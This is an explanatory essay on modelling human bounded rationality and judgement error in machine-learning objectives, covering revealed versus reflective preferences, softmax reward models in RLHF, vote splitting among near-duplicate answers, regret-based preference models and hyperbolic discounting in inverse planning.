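# Modelling human bounded rationality and judgement error in machine learning objectives

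## Why is what people do a poor guide to what they want?

Many machine learning systems learn from records of human behaviour. A video service learns from what its viewers watched, a program that reads x-rays learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and a chat assistant learns from the answers human raters preferred. The people behind these records are short of time, attention and sometimes self-control, so the records mix what people want or know with the mistakes they make. Researchers who model bounded rationality try to separate the two by including an explicit account of human error in the quantity that training optimises. Their ideas come mostly from economics and psychology, and many are older than these systems.

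### Limited choosers and their errors

Traditional economic theory assumed that people knew their options, had stable preferences and could work out which option ranked highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing this "economic man" with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Bounded rationality is decision making under limits on time, knowledge, attention and computing power.

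In Simon's example, a person selling a house may receive offers one at a time, so they set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take an offer that beats it. Chess players search in a similar way, looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position and ignoring most of the alternatives. Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions and estimated that it cut about 10²⁴ legal continuations to fewer than 100. The shortcut is sensible, but it means that a choice shows what someone will accept, which may not be what they most want. A sale at $16,000 doesn't show that the seller would have been indifferent to $25,000. Similarly, someone who clicks the first tolerable search result might have preferred a later one.

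Simon's chooser settles for good enough, but later psychologists showed that shortcuts can also lead people wrong in predictable directions. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) compared intuitive judgement to the way the eye uses blur to estimate distance. Blur is usually a helpful cue, but it makes things look too far away in haze and too near in clear air. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times as high (0.7/0.3, squared) for the subjects told there were 70 engineers, but both sets of subjects gave essentially the same answers. They judged by resemblance to a stereotype and neglected the proportions,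 even when the sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession.

An error of this sort is a bias, meaning it goes in the same direction across people or occasions. Noise is error that varies without a consistent direction. Suppose a tumour is 20 mm long and three clinics each measure it four times.

| Clinic | Measurements (mm) | Bias (average error) | Noise (spread of errors) | Mean squared error |
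| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 23, 23, 23, 23 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 20, 26, 20, 26 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The last column uses the rule that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, which Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Clinics A and B are equally bad by that measure, but clinic B's measurements are better for training a model. A model that minimises squared error moves towards the average label, so more measurements from clinic B bring it closer to 20, while more from clinic A leave it at 23.

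Noise can still be large enough to matter. Kahneman is mainly interested in variation between people who do the same job. The interview mentions an insurer whose underwriters differed by about 55 percent on the same case, while its executives had expected about 10 percent.

### How behaviour enters an objective

An objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. In click prediction, the developer has a log of which items each person saw and whether they clicked (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The model outputs a probability p of a click, and training lowers the loss

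−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

averaged over the log. The average is lowest when p equals the true frequency of clicking. A perfect model under this objective gives exactly how often a person will click on such an item, and no term in the formula refers to whether the person was glad of it.

Commercial feeds use more elaborate versions of this scheme. The social network X released its feed code in January 2026. PPC Land, a trade outlet, described the feed's ranking as based on predictions of engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies or watch time. According to xAI's description of the code, a model predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of these probabilities.

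When developers automate expert work, y is an expert's label, such as a radiologist's diagnosis, and training rewards agreement with it. Developers seldom have anything more reliable to train on. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that even a biopsy result is often one pathologist's judgement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chat assistants, relies on people's choices. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they think is better. Developers then fit a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is, to give the picked answers higher scores, usually assuming that better answers are picked more often but not always (the softmax choice model). Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. The scores reflect whatever reliably influences the raters' choices, including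 things the raters would reject if they thought about it.

### Three meanings of "preference"

Revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices. Stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Reflective preference, sometimes called "normative preference", is what the person would choose after informed deliberation.

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept that a child who chooses chocolate over vanilla prefers chocolate, but they reject the same inference for a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so the worker's choice probably reflects confusion about risk as well as any taste for it.

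The definition of reflective preferences is less settled. Beshears and colleagues define them by a person's actual interests. Kleinberg and colleagues define them by a procedure, choosing "more deliberately and consciously", and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. The procedural definition is easier to work with because a researcher can slow people down, inform them and let them choose again. But deliberation doesn't always improve people's choices. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that practised automatic responses can beat deliberate ones in a predictable environment, and Kahneman told Nesterak of a study in which people who analysed their choice of poster at length may have ended up less happy with it.

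Recent evidence suggests that asking people what they will like yields information that their behaviour does not. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a prompt on the film-rating site MovieLens that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Members' guesses correlated 0.69 with the ratings they later gave, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. However, the trained recommenders ranked each member's films about as well as the member did.

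The drawback is low coverage, since members ignored 98.8 percent of the prompts and only 551 of 26,020 guesses led to a usable later rating. Those 551 are also an unusual set, because people rate films they chose to watch. And since the outcome was itself a rating, the study measures how well people foresee their liking for a film, not whether they would consider the evening well spent.

### The inversion problem

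Kleinberg and colleagues call a task an inversion problem when its real target is an unmeasured mental state that someone must infer from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander cannot see out and can measure only how long each pulse of sound takes to return. The commander can calculate a distance from that time because the speed of sound in water depends in a known way on temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 metres per second, a two-second round trip means the object is 1,500 metres away. Without the physics, a statistician with a million recorded echoes might predict the next echo time very well but still could not tell the commander the distance.

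Behavioural data can misrepresent what people want, even though a click looks like a vote. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry keeps milk in stock and finds new foods the owner enjoys. But the owner cannot resist crisps, and had kept the habit in check by buying only a few small bags. The pantry records that crisps are eaten whenever they are in the house, so it orders large bags, then more of them. The owner eats far more crisps than before and regrets it. The pantry fails because its maker assumed that people want whatever they eat. Greed does not explain the failure, because the story stipulates that the maker earns money only if owners are pleased in the long run.

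More data on what people do would not be enough to show what they want. Suppose two people each finish an open bag of crisps on nine evenings out of ten. One enjoys the crisps and stands by the habit, while the other wishes every morning that the bag had not been there. Their eating records are identical, so any method that uses only those records must treat them identically. Another thousand evenings of data would give a more precise estimate of the 0.9 probability but would not distinguish between them. To tell them apart, the designer needs a different kind of evidence and some account of how people's wants affect what they eat.

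*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on authenticity and recommenders, goes further and argues that second-order preferences, meaning what people want to want, cannot be inferred from behavioural data at all. The pantry story suggests this is a little too strong. Buying small bags was also behaviour, and it was good evidence of what the owner wanted on reflection, though only for someone with a theory of why people buy small bags.

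Combining more measures of the same kind does not help either. Engineers know how to trade off several goals, such as a short route against low fuel use, but Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this works when the data contain the goals. A weighted sum of predicted clicks, replies and reposts does not include satisfaction, the person's own judgement of how good the experience was.

Standard tests will not expose the gap between what people do and what they want. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats user behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. A recommender can therefore score well by matching what users do, even when they want something else.

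A shop that forecasts how many bags it will sell next week has a pure prediction problem and can ignore all of this. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that inversion problems are more common than pure prediction problems, perhaps by a lot. They base this on an impression rather than a count: they struggled to think of examples where behaviour plainly shows a mental state.

### Three sources of mismatch

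*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways behaviour misleads into three groups: fast thinking, "wants" that beat "shoulds", and social norms and the status quo. All three can push choices in a consistent direction, so a larger sample does not average them away.

People who lack the time, knowledge or motivation to decide carefully fall back on intuition, habit and whatever option is already in place. Most smokers want to quit, yet their purchases show steady demand for cigarettes. Beshears and colleagues report a similar gap at four companies that changed the default for joining the retirement savings plan. When new employees had to sign up, 25 to 43 percent were in the plan six months after hire. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent were. A model that treated enrollment as a sign of preference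 would estimate that most workers do not want to save this way if it were trained on the first arrangement, and that nearly all do if it were trained on the second. Asking workers to explain their choices only partly solves this problem because, as Morewedge and colleagues note, people often know what they decided by intuition but not how they decided it.

People have conflicting motives and tend to act on the one that is immediately rewarding. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films, then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. But the study they cite, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), examined DVD rentals by post from the Australian company Quickflix, and did not cover streaming or test recommendations. Its data cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 DVDs over four months of 2006.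 Customers kept an ordered queue of films, held three DVDs at a time and paid no late fees, so they chose what to rent in advance and decided each night what to watch.

The researchers scored each film by how much of a "should" it was (long-term value, as with a documentary) minus how much of a "want" (short-term pleasure, as with an action film). The same customer kept a film about 2 percent longer for each standard deviation increase in this score. At the extremes, that meant keeping a 1942 war documentary a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also returned two films in the opposite order to the one they rented them in 13.3 percent of the time when the film rented first was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3 percent of the time when it was less of one.

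These effects are real but small, and they shrank as customers gained experience. Milkman and colleagues interpret this as customers learning to curb a weakness, since people with a good reason to hold on to a documentary would have no cause to stop. In a separate survey of 121 people who had rented DVDs, 64.5 percent of those explaining such a reversal said the "want" film was more appealing at the time. Another 31.4 percent said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood, which may be sensible. The study supports the claim that people's choices in the moment differ from their plans in a predictable direction, but it doesn't measure how much a modern recommender widens the gap.

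**Social norms and the status quo.** People choose from what they are aware of, and on a large platform that is mostly what the recommender and the bestseller list show them. Recommenders need many observations of an item to predict well, so they favour items that are already popular. Morewedge and colleagues remark that without a good deal of engineering, *Harry Potter* would be recommended everywhere, even to readers of a French cookbook. When people then pick it, their choices add to the evidence that people want it.

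People's choices also depend on their friends and circumstances. Someone who values news about the economy may read about sport because their friends discuss it, or because it is all they can manage after work. Morewedge and colleagues say it is still disputed whether recommenders have produced "filter bubbles" across whole cultures, but they find firmer evidence that, in narrower domains, recommenders have reduced the variety of what people see and buy and raised the market share of popular items.

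## How does a training objective allow for random human error?

The simplest way to account for human error in an objective is to treat all of it as noise. In the softmax choice model behind most reward models, people make mistakes at random, and more often when the options are close in value. Much of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, also uses this model.

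### From random utility to softmax

Economists derive the model from random utility. A person gives each option a score, U = r + ε, where r is the option's reward and ε is a random disturbance, and takes the option with the highest score. The statistician Germán Rodríguez gives the standard result for independent disturbances that follow a Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is exp(−e^(−x)). The chance of choosing option i is then e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^(r_j) over all the options.

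A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, which is a wait whose chance of ending in the next moment is the same however long it has lasted. If option i's score is r_i plus independent Gumbel noise, we can therefore treat each option as a wait that ends at rate e^(r_i), and the option with the highest score is the one whose wait ends first. Each option's chance of ending first is its share of the total rate, so option i is chosen with probability e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j).

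To control the amount of noise, divide every disturbance by a number β, the rationality parameter. The rates become e^(βr_i), and with two options the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

Statisticians and psychologists reached the same formula without mentioning utility. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item in paired comparisons a positive strength v and modelled the probability that A beats B as v_A / (v_A + v_B). In 1959 Duncan Luce extended this to larger sets with the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Setting v = e^(βr) turns either version into softmax. In the 1960s the economist Daniel McFadden, who recalled the history in Access Magazine, drew on Luce and other psychologists to build a practical method for studying choices between distinct alternatives.

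McFadden used ε to represent differences in taste, not mistakes. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) read it the same way in *RLHF and IIA*, where each recipe has a basic appeal and each diner adds a personal liking for it. The mathematics is the same under both readings, so the model cannot distinguish taste from error. If 30 percent of annotators pick answer B, they may have made a mistake or may prefer B.

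The table gives the chance that the better option wins.

| | Reward gap 0.5 | Reward gap 1 | Reward gap 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| β = 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

As β approaches zero, choices become random. As it grows without limit, the better option always wins.

### The reward-model loss

To train a reward model, developers choose the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If an annotator picked answer w over answer l, that comparison adds

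−log [1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_w − r_l)))]

to the loss. Suppose β is 1 and the model currently puts A ahead of B by 2. A vote for A costs 0.13 and a vote for B costs 2.13. A few votes for B will shrink the gap without reversing it. If 75 annotators in 100 pick A, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 75 percent, which means a gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A model with no allowance for error would give the other 25 votes a probability of zero, and no set of rewards could fit them.

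Annotators' random errors are also informative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Annotators who compared the outcomes without error would rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the win was worth 9 or 11, so their labels could not show which action was better.

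If annotators make errors at the rates softmax predicts, comparing how often they make each choice shows whether a win is bigger than a loss. At β = 0.1, they would pick the safe result over a loss of 10 73 percent of the time. They would pick a win of 9 over the safe result 71 percent of the time, and a win of 11 about 75 percent of the time. This method only works if people's errors follow the softmax formula.

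### Careful annotators with mild preferences

The percentages in the table repeat along the diagonals because only the product of β and the reward gap enters the formula. An annotator who picks A 88 percent of the time might be careful and have a mild preference (β = 2, gap 1), or be less careful and have a strong one (β = 1, gap 2). We cannot distinguish these cases from any number of comparisons alone. Bierlaire makes the same point about economists' version of the model in *Choice with multiple alternatives*. Analysts usually set the scale parameter to 1 and let the other coefficients absorb it, but Bierlaire warns that it still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a particular setting.

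Fixing β at 1 is harmless if a system only has to rank answers, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. It can matter when the objective includes other terms. For example, chat assistant training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, and doubling every reward shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving the penalty would.

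A single β is also a problem when some annotators are more careful than others, because a careless group's strong preferences will look mild. Researchers have therefore fitted β separately to each type of feedback or let it vary between comparisons.

Theoretical work often assumes that β is known. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. Their main guarantees assume a softmax expert whose β the learner knows. If the learner has the wrong β, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

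### When most people make the same mistake

Suppose a chat assistant produces two answers to a medical question. A is correct, B is wrong but sounds more confident, and 75 percent of annotators prefer B. The loss is lowest when P(A over B) is 0.25, so

β(r_A − r_B) = ln(0.25/0.75) = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.1.

At β = 1, the reward model scores the correct answer 1.1 below the wrong one. The gap is −2.2 at β = 0.5 and −0.55 at β = 2. Dividing by a positive number never changes the gap's sign, so no fixed positive β can rank the correct answer above the wrong one. A negative β would, but it would also reverse every comparison that the annotators got right.

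The problem is the assumption that the disturbances ε have the same distribution for every option, which means they favour neither side and the better option must win more than half the time. The model can therefore represent noise but not bias. It works for annotators whose errors scatter around the truth, like the first clinic's tumour measurements, and fails for annotators who err consistently in one direction, like the clinic that always measured 3 mm too long. More data would not correct this error, and the reward model would pass the usual tests because it predicts the votes correctly.

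A designer who suspects that confident wording misleads people could subtract a term c for it, making the probability depend on (r_A − r_B) − c at β = 1. But a gap of +1 with c = 2.1 fits these votes exactly as well as a gap of −1.1 with c = 0. The designer needs evidence from outside these votes about the effect of confident wording to choose between them.

### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, causes a separate problem when people choose from more than two options. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds an identical service with blue buses. Presumably half the town still drives, and the bus passengers split between the two colours. But softmax predicts a third for each option, because it must keep the odds between car and red bus at one to one and the blue bus is as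 good as the red. The formula gives the blue bus an independent disturbance, although anyone who dislikes the red bus will dislike the blue one for the same reasons.

The red bus/blue bus problem is common in text because there are many ways to write nearly the same answer. Xu and colleagues show that this can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 percent prefer another, and annotators choose among two near-identical versions of the popular answer and one version of the other. The majority splits its vote, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent, and the fitted reward of the less popular answer is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the same people had compared one answer of each kind, it would have been lower by about 0.41.

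Xu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and simulated the annotators with GPT-4. These annotators chose GPT-4's fuller answers over GPT-3.5's shorter ones about 70 percent of the time. The reward model matched the annotators' choice in about 70 percent of test pairs after training on 800 pairs, but in less than half after training on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

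Vote splitting explains the result. The three GPT-4 answers share 70 percent, so each gets about 23 percent, less than the 30 percent that went to the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, so it shows that vote splitting can produce this result but not how often it does damage in practice.

The problem also gets worse as the system that writes the candidate answers improves. Xu and colleagues give a formula for a simplified case with two kinds of answer. If the language model writes the popular kind 80 percent of the time and annotators choose from sets of four, training favours the unpopular kind unless the majority that prefers the popular kind exceeds about 66 percent.

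Xu and colleagues accept that the usual practice of collecting pairs largely avoids this, but it may not avoid every effect of duplicates. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-duplicate answers to the data can significantly change the reward function that standard RLHF learns. They propose weighting each answer according to how similar it is to the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which RLHF favoured the majority's choice when the data covered two options, but switched almost entirely to the other of the two when the data included a third.

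### What are people comparing?

A chat annotator usually judges one answer at a time, but annotators in robotics and games often compare short clips of behaviour. The developer then has to decide which property of a clip should play the part of r. The usual choice is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people respond more to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

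regret = V(start) − [rewards during the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that position. The softmax formula stays the same, except that the clip with lower regret is now the one more likely to win.

In a simple game, a player starts five steps from a goal and loses one point per step until reaching it. One clip shows the player taking two steps towards the goal, which loses 2 points and leaves 3 more to lose, so the regret is zero. Another clip shows two steps away from the goal, which also loses 2 points but leaves 7 more to lose, so the regret is 4. The summed rewards are equal, so a model based on them predicts an even split between the clips. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the clip that heads for the goal.

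Another drawback of summed reward is that it can predict the same choices for rewards that lead to different behaviour. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But if each step previously carried a penalty of 1, it now earns 1, and a system trained on the new rewards would avoid the goal to keep earning points. Predictions based on regret do change, because the best course of action is now different.

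Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Subjects learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays small running costs. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects. Because they had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's true sum of rewards and regret and see which predicted the choices better.

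The regret model predicted people's choices best, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for coin flipping. These losses mean that the models typically gave probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent to the choice a person actually made, so the improvement is real but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The regret model also produced better learned rewards, mainly when data were scarce. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 90. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

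A regret model requires more of annotators, who must be able to recognise good play. It also assumes that they judge decisions rather than luck, so they would mark someone down for buying a lottery ticket even if it won. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), considers what happens when people judge by regret but the developer fits a model that assumes they judge by summed reward. The fitted "reward" then measures how each action compares with the best one available.

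### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the assumed choice model, rather than improve the model. Using the delivery game, they showed some subjects each clip's summed reward or regret on screen. They taught others to calculate one of the two quantities, with practice pairs and feedback. For a third set, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" (for summed reward) or "better decision-making" (for regret).

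The table shows how often subjects chose the clip that the target model ranks higher, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Change | Subjects per group | Target: summed reward | Target: regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values on screen | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
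| New question only | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In every control group, people's choices already matched regret more closely than summed reward, as the earlier study would predict. Showing the values on screen worked well for both targets, but a real developer could not do this, since the rewards are what the developer is trying to learn. Training worked within the same game, but training in regret did not carry over to a new game with different rewards, and subjects trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to add up rewards. The new question had a modest effect for summed reward and almost no effect for regret. In another version of the game with random teleporting, the decision-making question lowered agreement with regret from 66 to 61 percent, although the difference was not statistically significant.

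The training result is less impressive than it looks. Only the control group saw a neutral question. The researchers asked subjects trained on summed reward which path had "the highest score so far", so the experiment partly shows that people can answer the question they are asked. The groups were also small, and the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

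Closer agreement with the model did not always produce better rewards either. Subjects trained on summed reward followed it much more closely than the control group did, yet the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but in their summary of results they mark this case as a change for the worse. They partly attribute the failure to the constant-shift problem, and adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the goal early improved the results.

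People will also apply a rule that they only half accept. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), subjects trained on summed reward rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. In a game with known rewards, a researcher can check whether the labels still lead to the right rewards. A chat assistant's answers have no known rewards to check against, so a developer who trained annotators this way could end up measuring how well they had learned the developer's rule.

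## How are impatience, false beliefs and limited attention modelled?

Softmax noise alone can't represent systematic errors, so researchers also model how a person plans, including their false beliefs, how they weigh the future and what they fail to notice.

### Inferring wants, beliefs and limits together

The usual method is Bayesian inverse planning. A researcher writes a program that plans as a person might, runs it under many settings, and works out which settings best explain what the person did.

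1. List the candidates. Each is a combination of wants, beliefs and limits (such as impatience or a short memory), and each gets a prior probability.
2. Simulate each candidate's planning to find the probability of every available action. This step usually applies softmax to how good the actions look to that candidate.
3. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions the person actually took. The result is the candidate's likelihood.
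4. Multiply each likelihood by its prior, and rescale so that the results sum to one.

Suppose a colleague walks past a café to a noodle shop, finds it closed, and comes back to eat at the café. The colleague wants either noodles or café food, and either believes the noodle shop is open or knows it is closed. We first give each of the four combinations a probability of 25 percent. Suppose the simulated planner assigns a 90 percent chance to the walk if the colleague wants noodles and believes the shop is open, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. After we see the walk, the probability that the colleague wanted noodles and believed the shop was open rises to 75 percent, and the other three combinations fall to about 8 percent each. We should be 83 percent confident that the colleague wanted noodles, although they ate at the café. If we had assumed that the colleague knew the shop was closed,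 we would have learned nothing from the walk about what they wanted.

Cognitive limits are modelled as further settings of the planner. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) infer how many steps ahead a planner looks and how many recent facts it can remember. Their simulated players click to reveal values hidden in a branching tree, losing a point per click, then choose a path through it. A player with a memory of two remembers only the last two values. The researchers found that no single tree was best for every purpose, so what we can learn about someone's limits depends on the task we watch them do. For example, if we watch players on a tree two levels deep, we can't tell one who looks two steps ahead from one who looks three.

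The researcher has to supply the list of candidates and usually fix some of the settings. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that analysts often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities and that their discounting is known, which leaves only the reward to infer. When the reward is obvious, analysts can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the server's reward to infer what servers believed about where to aim. A system called AutoToM, described in *Who Knows What* (2026), now automates some of this work by selecting the relevant mental variables.

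### Discounting and changes of mind

Impatience usually enters the planner through a discount function, which shrinks a reward according to how long the person must wait for it. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward R by the same factor γ for every step of delay, so after d steps it is worth Rγ^d. Hyperbolic discounting values it at

R / (1 + kd),

where a larger k means more impatience. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so people can change their minds as a reward gets closer. The table gives the values at k = 1.

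| When the rewards arrive | Value of 10 | Value of 15 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 now, 15 one step later | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10 in five steps, 15 in six | 1.7 | 2.1 | 15 |

Someone with these preferences plans to wait for the 15, then takes the 10 when it becomes available. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because the 15 is worth 1.5γ times as much as the 10 however far away both are. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. It also cites decades of experiments suggesting that the hyperbolic curve fits human behaviour better, although most inverse reinforcement learning still assumes the exponential one.

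Economists often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) traces to David Laibson's 1997 work. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) defines it by multiplying the value of whatever happens now by a number b greater than 1 and discounting everything later exponentially. With b = 2 and no other discounting, a reward of 10 now counts as 20, so it is preferred to 15 later. If both rewards are in the future, neither is multiplied by b, so the 15 is preferred.

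A reversal doesn't prove that someone is impatient. A perfectly patient person can show one too if their forecasts of future rewards contain noise whose variance grows in proportion to the delay, d. If rewards average zero, the best estimate multiplies each forecast by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the noise variance per step divided by the variance of the rewards. This is the hyperbolic formula again, but here k measures poor foresight. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) likewise notes that quasi-hyperbolic discounting is only one of the models that can explain reversals.

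According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, whereas reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter that makes the calculations converge. Treating it as a tuning parameter is harmless when training a robot, but in a model of a person, a default setting of 0.99 is an assumption about how patient that person is.

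### Naive and sophisticated planners

A person's choices depend on both their discount function and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Naive planners assume that they will stick to today's plan, while sophisticated planners predict what they will actually want later.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. At k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile from the start:

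−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive planner buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated planner foresees this and doesn't buy one. Someone resolute enough to follow the original plan joins and exercises. All three behave differently despite having the same reward function and the same k. The sophisticated planner would also look the same as someone who has no interest in exercise.

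Sophistication can also help people to act sooner. In an example that Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan adapt from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, a task costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. Suppose b is 2. On Thursday, doing the task now feels like a cost of 2, so the naive planner decides to do it on Friday at a cost of 1.5. On Friday it feels like a cost of 3, so they put it off again until Saturday. The sophisticated planner knows on Thursday that if they wait, they will end up doing the task on Saturday. They do it on Thursday because 2 is less than 2.25.

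Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove that a sophisticated planner's cost is at most b times the lowest possible, whereas a naive planner's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When the task is to collect rewards instead, naive planners always get at least 1/b of the best possible total, but sophisticated planners can get a tiny fraction of it. People may also fall between the two, knowing that they are biased but misjudging by how much, which adds another parameter to infer.

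### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) combined hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs in one planning model and inferred both along with the person's preferences. Their setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent someone enjoying a doughnut and regretting it soon after.

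Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and stops at the shop to eat. This looks like a mistake whatever she wanted. If she wanted a doughnut, the shop's other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and reaches the café.

The same preferences can produce both routes. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the café gives 2 on arrival and 8 a step later. The near doughnut shop is three steps away, the far one is four, and the café is six by the short route or eight by the detour. At k = 1, the options have these values.

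| Option | Without discounting | From the start | From the far doughnut shop's door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Café, short route | 10 | 1.29 | 2.67 |
| Café, detour | 10 | 1.02 | – |
| Near doughnut shop | 2 | 0.90 | – |
| Far doughnut shop | 2 | 0.67 | 6.00 |

A naive planner takes the short route towards the café because that plan has the highest value at the start, 1.29. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 2.67, so the planner goes in. A sophisticated planner predicts that the short route would end at the far doughnut shop, which is worth 0.67, so it takes the detour, the best remaining option.

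Evans and colleagues inferred a person's rewards, beliefs, k and amount of softmax noise from the observed route. They started with a uniform prior over a bounded range for each of these settings, and also allowed for a person who doesn't discount at all. They then calculated how well each combination explained the route. Alice's route implied that she either acted very randomly or was naive. If she was naive, she must have preferred the café to the doughnuts, because she headed there, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

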